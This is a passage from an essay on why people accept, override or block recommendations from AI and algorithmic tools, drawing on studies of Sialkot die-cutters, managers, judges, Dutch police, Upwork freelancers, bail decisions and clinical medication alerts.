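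An AI system may produce hundreds of recommendations a week, too many for anyone to risk their reputation on each one. People are more likely to champion the tool itself, as peer champions did in the Kenyan clinics described later, than its individual recommendations.

### The soccer-ball makers of Sialkot

The best evidence about gatekeepers comes from an experiment that didn't involve AI. Factories in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million soccer balls a year. The most common design uses 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather using a press and a hand-held metal die. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes a die the research team invented to get more pentagons from each sheet by arranging them in the densest known packing.

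By a conservative estimate, the die cut the cost of leather per pentagon by 6.76% and total costs by about 1%, a worthwhile saving in an industry where profit margins average 8%. In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. They gave another 18 firms $300 in cash, which was the value of the die, and gave 79 firms nothing. They expected the 35 to start using the die quickly and planned to study how it spread to the rest.

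The die barely spread. By August 2013, 15 months later, five of the 35 firms had made more than 1,000 balls with it, and so had one firm that had received nothing. That firm, among the largest in the city, had bought 40 of the dies on 15 occasions, which is strong evidence that the die worked.

When the researchers asked the other firms why they weren't using the new die, the most common answer was that employees resisted it. More than 90% of firms paid cutters purely by the piece. The die slowed cutters down while they learned to use it, and perhaps slightly after that, so if the rate stayed the same, they would earn less while the owner kept all the savings on leather. Some cutters told owners that the die was no good. The large firm that bought 40 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus, so they had much less to lose.

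Atkin and colleagues model this as a conversation between an owner who doesn't know what a new technology is worth and a cutter who does. When the cutter is paid a fixed piece rate, the model has an equilibrium in which the cutter advises the owner against adopting a die like the researchers', and the owner follows the advice.

It can be reasonable for an owner to listen to cutters despite their obvious interest. Suppose salesmen offer him ten dies over the years. Six are slow and save nothing, two are slow but save leather, and two are fast and cheap to run. The cutters welcome the two fast ones and complain about the other eight. When the owner hears complaints, the odds are three to one that the die is useless, so he does well to reject it. But he also rejects both of the dies that would have saved him leather. The cutters' advice is informative on average, but it doesn't help him tell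 which of the dies they dislike would save leather.

The researchers then tested whether incentives were the problem. In September 2013, 31 of the original 35 firms were still in business. The researchers reminded 16 of them about the benefits of the die and offered another demonstration. They gave the other 15 the same reminder, explained to the owner the conflict over pay, and offered bonuses to one cutter and one printer if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. Printers were included because the die also required a small change to their work. The bonuses were $150 for the cutter and $120 for the printer, roughly a month's earnings.

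Each group contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. In the bonus group, eight firms accepted the offer and five adopted the die within six months. No firm in the other group adopted it in that period, and one did in the following six months. Atkin and colleagues estimate that the offer raised the probability of adoption by 27 to 32 percentage points, from a base of 16%. The sample is small, but the result remains statistically significant in tests designed for small samples.

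The die would save a typical firm about $413 a month, so the two bonuses would pay for themselves in about three weeks. Owners could have offered the bonuses at any time. Atkin and colleagues suggest that the owners hadn't thought of it, or that changing how they paid people seemed more trouble than it was worth.

Forgetfulness is unlikely to explain the result, since both groups got a reminder. The researchers also argue that the bonus was too small to have worked simply by subsidizing the cost of switching, given how few firms had adopted a free die. But owners in the bonus group also learned about the conflict of interest, which the other group didn't hear about, and watched a cutter use the die. An owner who has seen the die work no longer depends on what the cutter says about it. The experiment can't separate the effects of the bonus, the information, and the demonstration.

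Unlike surveys of executives, this experiment let researchers know independently that the unwelcome proposal was correct for nearly every firm. It is good evidence that people can block correct advice when their pay is at stake, even if the stakes are quite small. The cutters weren't facing redundancy, since the die would if anything slightly increase demand for their skills. The experiment can't provide a likelihood ratio, because the researchers handed out no bad dies to see whether the cutters would block those too.

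The same problem would arise with an AI system that recommended cutting patterns. The owner could read its estimate of the savings, but he would probably ask the cutters whether the pattern worked on a real press. The system might also be learning from waste figures the cutters recorded.

### Managers and news of job losses

The gatekeepers in Sialkot were workers, but Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on managers in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*. They recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and United Kingdom through an online panel and randomly showed each manager one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One video summarized research on how AI raises productivity, another summarized research on how it may displace workers, and a control video gave generic facts about AI companies. The managers then rated how likely they were to adopt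 AI in their teams and to argue for it at work.

Those who saw the video about displacement scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower than the control group. About two thirds of them fell below the control group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. The video about productivity had no significant effect on average, but it made managers who knew little about AI more willing to argue for it. Over 70% of managers already felt positive about AI before they watched anything, and only 13% expected it to displace labour.

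This looks like an effect of palatability. Evidence that AI can replace workers gives managers no reason to think it would serve the company badly, and might even suggest it would serve the company well. Yet managers who saw this evidence rated AI's benefits lower and its risks higher, and the two shifts explained the change in their intentions about equally. People seem to judge a technology less useful once they dislike what it might do. The effect was also larger among managers who had been expecting to hire, who presumably had growing teams to protect.

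The displacement video also lowered managers' staffing intentions, by 0.2 standard deviations. This fits less well with the idea that managers were guarding the size of their teams, because they should then have kept their hiring plans while turning against AI. Merritt and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for keeping things as they are. Some managers may also have been thinking of their employees' welfare rather than their own position.

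The experiment measured intentions minutes after a video, on scales from 1 to 5. A manager who feels uneasy about AI may still install it when the chief executive asks, and some participants may have given the answers the video seemed to encourage. The sample also ranged from first-line supervisors to senior leaders, who differ greatly in what they can block. The managers judged AI in general rather than a particular recommendation, so the results are more relevant to adopting AI than to following its recommendations.

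### The judges who ignored a risk tool

Gatekeepers can usually block a recommendation by ignoring it, without refusing it outright. Since 2020, courts in Pennsylvania have had a tool that estimates the risk that a convicted person will reoffend. It adds up points for things like age and prior convictions. For people it rates as low or high risk, it recommends that the judge get more information before sentencing, usually by ordering a report from the probation department. It was meant to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) draws on interviews with 15 judges and 8 other officials. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the recommendation, and neither could recall a case where it had affected what they did. The state sentencing commission's own analysis also found no effect on how often judges ordered reports.

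The obvious possible explanation is that judges want to protect their authority. One judge said within the first ten seconds of the interview that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot." Nine said, unprompted, that judges don't like being told what to do, though none thought this described themselves. Pruss cites earlier studies in which police officers and legal professionals stalled or spoiled the data to resist algorithms that could monitor their performance.

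But the judges' desire to protect their authority explains little in this case. Most of them followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion far more than an optional prompt does. Four strongly supported other risk tools, but only one of those four regularly consulted this one. These judges come close to providing the test for political motives described earlier, because they had little objection to algorithms in their courtrooms and still largely ignored the tool.

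The most common reason judges didn't use the tool was that it gave them no useful information. It displayed the words "Additional Information" for both low-risk and high-risk defendants, so judges couldn't tell them apart. In many counties, the report it recommended contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Several judges didn't know where the recommendation appeared on the sentencing form. One didn't believe the tool was in use in their county and called a supervising judge during the interview to check.

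An earlier version of the tool showed judges the person's risk score and how it compared with other people's. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public statements about the tool, overwhelmingly negative. Critics argued that it would reproduce racial bias, and probation officers complained about the extra work. The commission was legally required to produce something, so it removed the most controversial parts one at a time. In the words of one probation officer, it was "trying to make certain groups happy." The version that reached judges offended fewer people but gave judges almost no information.

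Politics shaped the outcome years before any judge reviewed a recommendation. Other people had already removed most of the advice, so someone who measured only how judges responded would wrongly conclude that the judges had rejected it. This was a loss only if the original tool would have done more good than harm, which the interviews can't establish. Pruss, who discloses that she has campaigned against such technology, thinks states should abandon these tools altogether.

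### The police officers who replaced the predictions

Other gatekeepers change a recommendation before passing it on. *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of the Dutch police, who had introduced a machine learning system to predict where and when crimes such as burglary would occur. Police managers were supposed to use the predictions to decide where to send officers, but they found the system foreign and left it to intelligence officers, who until then had done low-status work searching databases.

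At first the intelligence officers copied every prediction into a long list, which the managers didn't want to read. The officers then tried to find out why the system made particular predictions so they could explain them. The data scientists sent them a list of the variables the system used, but couldn't say which ones had led to a given prediction. When an officer reported that the system was predicting car burglaries where cars weren't allowed, a data scientist replied that the place really was a parking area.

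So the officers began to edit the predictions, cutting the times from an average of 28 to five and the locations from 56 to two. They dropped whatever made no sense to them and added details such as poor locks or the names of possible suspects. The managers liked this much better and invited the officers to present their advice at management meetings.

Eventually the officers stopped relying on the system and used their own spreadsheet tool, which summarized past crimes and made no predictions. They didn't tell the managers. The head of the intelligence department said that managers "just need a clear recommendation" and didn't need to know which tools had produced it. By the end, the officers presented a single slide, and the managers usually followed the recommendation on it.

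This police station's AI system appeared successful. Managers acted on advice they believed was based on it, and they credited it with much of a 47% fall in burglaries, although burglary may have been falling for other reasons. A count of how often managers accepted the system's recommendations would have been high, but it would have measured how often they accepted advice from the people who summarized the system's output. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the managers kept formal authority, while real authority passed first to the system and then to the people summarizing it.

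The officers had good reason to distrust the predictions, but they also gained a great deal by replacing them, rising from a back office to what one of them called "a seat at the table." Either motive could explain why they replaced the predictions, so the case can't show which mattered more. It does show that the managers rewarded brevity and confidence, which an intelligence officer can supply whether or not the advice is right.

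### Advice that crosses departments

An AI system can also intrude on employees' turf because its advice is good. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* describes ten months of fieldwork at an online clothing retailer where data scientists built an algorithm to recommend what stock to buy. The company had divided buying among teams and then among individuals, so that one person bought men's denim and another bought denim for plus-size women. At first, the algorithm made a separate plan for each buyer. When the data scientists let it plan for a whole team at once, it found plans that scored better on the company's own performance measures. For example, it could combine styles that belonged to different buyers or suggest masculine styles for women, options that buyers had missed because their work was divided.

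An algorithm that plans for two departments together can always choose the same plans it would have made for them separately, so by its own measure its best joint plan is never worse and will often be better. But the improvement usually comes from moving resources from one department to the other. Suppose the last $100,000 in the denim budget earns $10,000 in profit and would earn $30,000 if spent on dresses. Moving it gains the company $20,000 but takes $100,000 from the denim buyer's budget, which gives her a reason to find fault with the recommendation even though it is correct.

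The improvements a company leaves undone will tend to be those that involve more than one department, because no one person has both the information to see them and the authority to carry them out. An AI system with data from the whole company will find many of these, such as closing one of two duplicate reporting teams. As companies give AI systems access to more of their data, a growing share of the systems' best recommendations may therefore be unwelcome because someone would lose something.

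Boundaries between departments are useful, though, because people can think about only so many decisions at once, and a buyer responsible for one kind of clothing can learn it thoroughly. She may know things the algorithm doesn't measure, such as that a supplier is about to fail or that customers return a certain cut. When several buyers share a plan, it may also be unclear who is responsible if it fails.

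At this retailer the boundaries partly gave way, and the company began to rethink how it divided decisions among its buyers. Conditions there were unusually favourable. The retailer employed more than 100 data scientists, and the researchers chose it for its record of adopting algorithms successfully. They contrast it with workplaces in earlier studies, where workers undercut or discredited an algorithm to keep the existing order.

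### When gatekeepers have a point

A recommendation can be correct for an organization and still harm people with legitimate interests, so the word "gatekeeper" can make reasonable objectors sound like obstacles. The cutters in Sialkot were being asked to accept lower pay so that their employers could earn more. Their resistance hurt the firms, but it was hardly unreasonable. In Pennsylvania, people who feared racial bias in sentencing were protecting defendants, who had no say in the design of the tool.

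A reviewer who dismisses a gatekeeper's objection as self-interested can miss a serious flaw in the plan. The Pennsylvania probation officers said they didn't want more work, but they were also correct that the state had set aside no money for it. If judges had followed the tool, some low-risk defendants might have waited in jail for 60 days or more while an overloaded department wrote a report that their minor offences didn't call for.

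Open objections of this kind do much less damage than the ones in Sialkot. The probation officers named their interest and made a claim anyone could check against a budget. If the cutters had said the die saved leather but slowed them down, and asked for a higher rate, the owners could have worked out that it was worth paying. Instead, the cutters misled the owners about the die itself, and the owners had no easy way to find out. The Dutch managers were in an even weaker position because they didn't know anyone had replaced the predictions, so they had no reason to ask whether the replacement was better.

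## Credit and blame

The cutters in Sialkot resisted the new die because it threatened their pay. Reviewers also care what other people will conclude about them. Colleagues decide how much *credit* a reviewer deserves for a good result, and especially whether it shows that the reviewer is good at the job. They also decide how much *blame* the reviewer deserves for a bad one, and a reviewer who is blamed may miss a promotion or lose an election.

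Suppose the chief operating officer closes the duplicated sales team because an AI system recommended it. If the closure saves money, the board may conclude that the system found the saving and the officer only signed the order. If it causes chaos, he can point out that he followed the company's own system. Following the recommendation reduces both his credit and his blame. So whether or not the advice is correct, he has a reason to override it if he mainly wants to look capable, and a reason to follow it if he mainly fears blame.

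### Workers with an evaluator watching

The best evidence on credit comes from the field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. In July 2025 the economist David Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, for half an hour's work. Each worker sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. After the worker categorised a picture, an AI system gave its own answer. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch. Almog told the workers, truthfully, that the system was right 85% of the time.

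The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get a second job at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups. For one group, the specialist would see only each worker's final accuracy. For the other two, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to score them only on how accurate they would be if they repeated the AI-assisted task.

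Workers switched their answers on 26.2% of images when the specialist could see the switches, compared with 30.5% when the specialist could not, even though workers who trusted those instructions had no obvious reason to mind being seen. On images where the worker and the system disagreed, switching fell from 64% to 56%. Final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The watched workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

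Being watched didn't make workers better at choosing which advice to follow. In a simulation, Almog randomly reversed 14% of the switches that other workers had made in private. Those workers' average gain from the AI's advice fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the watched workers' gain of 20.3 points. When watched workers did switch, they were right about as often as the others. Being watched therefore reduced their acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same proportion, leaving the likelihood ratio of their review roughly unchanged.

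Almog expected reassurance to help. One of the two watched groups also learned that the specialist knew all the candidates had passed a careful screening and had good records on Upwork. Switching fell by 4.6 percentage points in this group and by 4.0 in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations and that they used the AI less to try to meet them.

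To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose one of three compliments to end the public feedback on their Upwork profile. Among workers whose AI use was private, 11.9% chose a sentence about confidence in their own judgment, and most chose one about effort. Among the watched workers, who believed the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more than average, 25.8% chose confidence. Almog had reminded them that heavy AI use might worry future employers, which may have suggested that they had something to make up for. But when he later asked workers which traits matter in AI-assisted jobs, without having them choose a compliment, they also ranked confidence first.

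### The price of a switch

The workers' fears matched how they judged others. Almog asked 93 of the watched workers who returned for the second job to score 20 profiles of other workers, each showing accuracy and AI use in the first job. The evaluators earned more if they gave high scores to people who then did well on the second job, where everyone would have the AI's help again. On average, one extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by 1 point and one extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36, so three more switches to the AI's answer lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

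Almog's model shows how such a penalty changes behaviour. Let *p* be the chance that a worker's first answer is right, as the worker sees it, and κ the chance that the AI's answer is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches whenever *p* is below κ. If the evaluator takes off λ for each switch, measured in units of accuracy, switching changes the expected score by

(κ − *p*) − λ.

The worker then switches only if *p* is below κ − λ. With κ at 0.85 and λ at 0.36, the cut-off is 0.49. A worker expecting this penalty would keep a first answer that was 60% likely to be right rather than switch to one that was 85% likely to be right.

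Prejudice may not explain the whole penalty. If two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably gave better first answers. But final accuracy already reflects those answers, so they should matter only insofar as 50 images are too few to measure accuracy well. That seems unlikely to justify a penalty more than a third as large as the weight on accuracy.

It is less certain that the stigma concerned AI. The specialist saw how often workers changed their answers, so they may have worried about looking indecisive. They might have behaved the same way with advice from a person, but Almog didn't test this.

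The effect appeared even when the observer's opinion couldn't affect pay. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports a smaller online experiment that offered 220 people a bonus that depended only on a correct answer. Everyone then joined a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won it. Half knew beforehand that the caller would also compare their AI use with the average. They used the AI 4.5 percentage points less than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

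### Why contradicting good advice can look clever

Observers may have a rational basis for admiring people who override advice. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, models decision makers who want others to think them able. In the model, they contradict other people's recommendations too often, and some avoid asking for advice even when it is free. Able people have good information of their own, so they have reason to disagree with others more often. Disagreement therefore becomes a sign of ability that less able people can imitate.

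Suppose an AI system makes yes-or-no recommendations and is right 80% of the time. Half of a company's reviewers are experts, whose own judgement is right 95% of the time, and half are novices, whose own judgement is right 60% of the time. Both groups' mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Reviewers know whether they are experts or novices, but the boss doesn't. The boss sees each decision and eventually learns whether it was right.

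An expert who disagrees with the system is right 83% of the time and should override it, but when a novice disagrees, the system is right 73% of the time and the novice should follow it. If everyone did this, only experts would override the system, so the boss would take any override as proof of expertise, even a mistaken one, since experts make mistakes too.

Novices would then gain by overriding the system as well. As more of them did so, an override would become weaker evidence of expertise, and a failed override would start to look bad, because novices' overrides fail more often. The incentive disappears when novices override the system in about 38% of their disagreements with it. At that point, the boss draws these conclusions from a single decision:

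| What the reviewer did | Who was right | Chance that the reviewer is an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the AI | Reviewer | 81% |
| Followed the AI | AI | 53% |
| Overrode the AI | AI | 25% |
| Followed the AI | Neither | 6% |

If a novice reviews 1,000 recommendations, 800 of them correct, the novice rejects 121 correct ones and 45 wrong ones. That makes 724 right decisions, compared with 800 from following the system every time. The likelihood ratio rises from 1 to 1.1 because even a novice's disagreement is slight evidence that the advice is wrong, but this evidence is too weak to justify an override.

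The argument depends on experts having good reason to disagree with the system. If the system were right more often than even the best reviewer on every kind of case, experts would follow it too, and an override would suggest poor judgement. The incentive to contradict AI advice should therefore weaken as AI systems improve, if observers notice the improvement. The Upwork experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will notice quickly. Every worker was less accurate alone than the AI system, and the workers knew its accuracy, but as evaluators they still rewarded people for using it less. They may have been thinking of the images that people find easy and the system gets wrong.

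### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Other experiments compare help from AI with help from people. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and they were right.

In one of the experiments that Dolan (2025) describes in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, participants read about employees who got help from AI, help from a colleague, or no help. They rated those helped by AI as lazier and less competent than the others, whatever the employee's age, gender or job. Employees therefore seem to lose more credit for help from AI than for the same help from a person, which Almog's experiments couldn't show. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, suggest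 this is because AI reduces the effort and ability that a result requires, so observers can infer less about a person from a good result.

The penalty also depended on who was judging and on the job. In another experiment, participants acting as managers chose between job candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, with their own pay depending on how well the candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI preferred candidates who didn't use it either, but managers who frequently used AI tended to prefer daily users. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared for digital tasks that suited AI, such as writing personalized emails, and participants thought AI users were a slightly better fit for those tasks than other candidates.

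These participants judged strangers from a brief description, and a colleague with a long record of hard work may lose less respect for using AI. Most of the descriptions were also about using AI tools in general. A manager could respect employees who use an AI tool but think less of those who never disagree with it.

Clinicians also rate physicians as less skilled when they use AI. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians in the Johns Hopkins hospital system to read about a physician choosing a new drug for a patient with diabetes and to rate the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 when the description didn't mention AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to check a decision, and 3.79 when the physician used it as the main tool for deciding.

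The lowest of these scores may reflect a reasonable worry about safety, since Yang and colleagues ran the survey in August 2024, when a physician who let a chatbot choose the drug might well have been careless. It is harder to explain why using AI to check a decision should lower a physician's score by almost a full point, because a physician who checks has done the same thinking as one who doesn't, and then more. The clinicians themselves rated generative AI as useful for making accurate assessments. But they volunteered from a mailing list of about 4,000 people, so their opinions may not be typical.

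Patients may also penalize AI use. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, published in October 2026, 1,030 people read advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They thought doctors who said they used AI were less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and they were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, which makes it less likely that the penalty will disappear as a generation used to AI grows up.

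### Cover for a mistake

In the example of the experts and novices, being wrong along with the AI system hurts a reviewer's reputation most. A reviewer who fears blame may see this as the safest way to be wrong, because some of the blame can fall on the system or whoever installed it.

The strongest evidence comes from bail hearings in Kentucky. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Soon after an arrest, a court officer telephoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the person had to put up money to leave jail. The officer could give the judge a simple scoring tool's rating (low, moderate or high) of the risk that the person would miss a court date or be arrested again. In June 2011, a state law began recommending release without money for everyone rated low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation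 by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk."

The law didn't change how the tool calculated risk. If recommendations work only by giving people information, this one should have made no difference to judges who already knew the risk level. Albright contrasts this with a model in which judges care about mistakes the public can see, such as releasing someone who then commits a crime. Nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well.

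Suppose that requiring money bail brings a judge 1 unit of trouble and a release that goes wrong brings 10 units of blame. The judge will release only people whose chance of misconduct is below 10%. If a recommendation shifts half of the blame to the legislature, a bad release brings the judge 5 units, and the judge will release anyone whose chance is below 20%, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

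Judges became more lenient after the law. Before it, they released about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The share then rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Part of this increase might have come from another change in the law, which required judges to consider the risk level, because some had previously skipped that step.

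Albright therefore looked at people near the line between moderate and high risk, who had similar scores but got different recommendations. The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions in these cases by up to 6.2 percentage points, from a base of 16%. Albright estimated that judges had used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law, based on the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40%.

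Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people with a minor charge and no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a tool to identify these people as low-risk, so new information is unlikely to explain the change.

Albright infers that the recommendation protected judges from blame, but didn't measure their fear of it. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright's explanation that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature." This explanation would be more convincing if judges who were more vulnerable to public anger had also responded more strongly. Judges may instead have thought they should do what the legislature asked, and some may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for refusing.

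A recommendation can protect a decision-maker from blame even if it is wrong. The Kentucky tool scored people from 0 to 24, and the legislature recommended leniency for scores below 14. A threshold of 4 would have matched how often judges were already lenient. The legislature set a higher threshold as a matter of policy, and a judge could have pointed to the law just as easily if that policy had been a poor choice.

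A recommendation can also expose decision-makers to more blame if they ignore it. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal over the low bail given to a man who later killed someone. Critics objected partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

### Judges before an election

If blame matters, judges should respond to advice differently when voters are paying attention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges in a place where they run in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

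The timing strongly suggests a political motive, since an election changes what a judge has to lose without changing how dangerous a defendant is. It is less clear that the judges wanted the algorithm to shield them from blame. Detention is less likely than release to cause a scandal, with or without an algorithm, so they may just have become more cautious about the defendants who seemed most dangerous. They had plenty of room to do so in ordinary times, since judges released 67% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, according to the online appendix by Angelova and colleagues.

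Following the algorithm more often did little to reduce the number of defendants who missed court or were rearrested. This is surprising, because Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Perhaps most of the extra people whom judges detained before the election would have attended court and avoided rearrest if released. The effect may also have been too small to detect, since only 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election. Greater adherence alone does not show that decisions have improved.

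Judges can also use an algorithm's output as cover without letting it affect their decisions. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts. Several said they feared the news media, and those in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision that could put them in it the next day. One judge admitted sometimes using a risk score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do."

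Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Judges often began by announcing that a statistically validated tool guided their decisions. They cited a score when it supported what they wanted to do, and otherwise said they were acting "despite" it and gave another reason. One judge set aside high scores for people with old criminal records, and ordered a man with a low score detained because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine. Some of these overrides may have been right, since the tool didn't account for weapons.

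This makes adherence hard to interpret. A judge might decide 100 cases without looking at the scores and happen to agree with 70 of them. If the judge later cites the score in those 70 cases and gives reasons for rejecting it in the other 30, court records will show 70% adherence to a tool that had no influence. The likelihood ratio could even be high, but it would measure the judge's own ability.

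Esthappan found that judges faced public criticism for releasing someone against a high risk score, but no comparable criticism for jailing someone against a low one. Fear of blame therefore makes reviewers follow cautious advice, but follow bold advice only if somebody else will clearly share the responsibility. In a company, this would favour recommendations to delay a product over recommendations to launch it, if a particular person would be blamed for a failed launch and nobody would be blamed for a missed opportunity.

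### Which motive wins

Whether a reviewer worries more about credit or blame probably depends on what other people can see. The specialist in the Upwork experiment saw each worker's total accuracy and total AI use. No single image mattered much, so workers had less to fear from one mistake than from looking dependent on AI. For a bail judge, by contrast, one bad release can end a career, and voters are unlikely to know how often the judge agrees with a risk tool.

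Some reviewers face both pressures at once. A radiologist who misses a tumour that an AI system flagged will have trouble explaining it, but may look replaceable if they accept every flag. The easiest way to satisfy both pressures is to override the system where a mistake is unlikely to be discovered and follow it where a mistake would be obvious. The radiologist would then appear independent and be protected from blame for the obvious mistakes. The hospital would benefit little, because the system's advice isn't necessarily more accurate where mistakes are easier to notice.

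The chief operating officer might do something similar with the sales team. He has a reason to present the closure as his own idea if he thinks it will go well, and to mention the AI system in every memo if he is unsure. A company that later reviewed the decisions its managers attributed to AI would find a disproportionate number of failures, even if the system's advice was no worse than the managers' own ideas.

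### When employers want AI used

Many employers now want their staff to use AI, which might remove the stigma of using it. *Inspired or entitled?*, published in October 2026, argues that as AI tools become standard, knowing who uses them becomes less informative, and colleagues respond more to the quality of the work that people produce with them. The Reif experiments support this to some extent, since frequent AI users were less inclined to think that other users were lazy.

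Training and encouragement may help as well. Almog discusses a study in which child-protection workers used an AI tool in deciding which families to investigate. The workers and the tool together did better than in most similar studies. Managers had encouraged the workers to consult the tool during team meetings, and training had shown them what information they had that the tool lacked. Almog suggests that this reduced the stigma, but the training could also have helped simply by teaching workers when to trust the tool.

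Other evidence suggests that the stigma can persist inside organizations. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour*, published in June 2026, found that employees looked down on colleagues they saw as dependent on AI and helped them less. The paper raises the possibility that this happens even where employers encourage AI use, but doesn't test it. Employers have much less control over whom employees choose to help than over which tools they use.

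The Upwork experiment may be the most informative about this question, although Almog didn't design it to study workplace mandates. The employer presented itself as a company that sold AI annotation services. Every worker had to look at the AI's recommendation whenever it differed from their own answer, so nobody could gain credit by avoiding the tool. Workers still followed its advice less when someone was watching. A mandate makes people adopt an AI system, but they can still show independence by overriding its recommendations.

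An employer could go further and reward staff for following the advice. In Almog's model, this makes λ negative, and workers switch to the AI's answer even when they have good reason to think their own is better. Accuracy falls, as it does when evaluators penalize AI use, and is highest when evaluators give AI use no weight either way. Almog instructed the specialist to ignore AI use and told the workers so, but the workers didn't act as if they believed it.

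## What clinicians do with computer advice

Hospitals have given prescribers computer advice for decades, so their records show how often people override advice they can't avoid seeing. *Clinical decision support* is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient while they are deciding what to do. A common form is the medication alert. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against things like the patient's allergies and other drugs, and displays a warning if it finds a problem. The doctor can usually dismiss the warning with a click. Many of these systems use fixed rules rather than AI, but the doctor is in much the same position as someone reviewing an AI recommendation.

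### Overridden alerts

Prescribers override most computer alerts about drugs that interact badly with each other. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Doctors can override most alerts and still be using good judgement if most alerts are useless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so a doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden the other 92.7%. The researchers chose drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so alerts in general are probably relevant more often.

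*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that prescribers often override alerts even where many unimportant warnings have been screened out. In the American primary care practices it covers, they accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and considered 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

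In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, probably because the alerts differed and some researchers judged overrides more strictly than others. The reasons that prescribers enter don't help much in judging whether an override was appropriate. One of the most common is "Will monitor", which a doctor could choose after careful thought or just to close the window. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

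### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for these overrides is *alert fatigue*, in which clinicians dismiss alerts because too many appear or too many are irrelevant. This is different from reading an alert and rejecting it for a good reason. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that matter. Fatigue brings the acceptance rates for correct and wrong alerts closer together, so the likelihood ratio of review falls towards 1. Politics unrelated to correctness has the same effect, so a hospital can't use its override rate to tell the two apart.

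Some direct evidence suggests that workload matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospital nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. But the data were partly self-reported, and the nurses who received more alerts may have worked on busier wards.

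Researchers often blame alert fatigue without measuring it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that said how to measure it. They suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. Clinicians who have stopped reading alerts would probably override every type at a similar rate, so large differences suggest that they are still choosing which alerts to override. In one study that Ray and colleagues discuss, interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. The doctors may have read these alerts and underestimated the danger.

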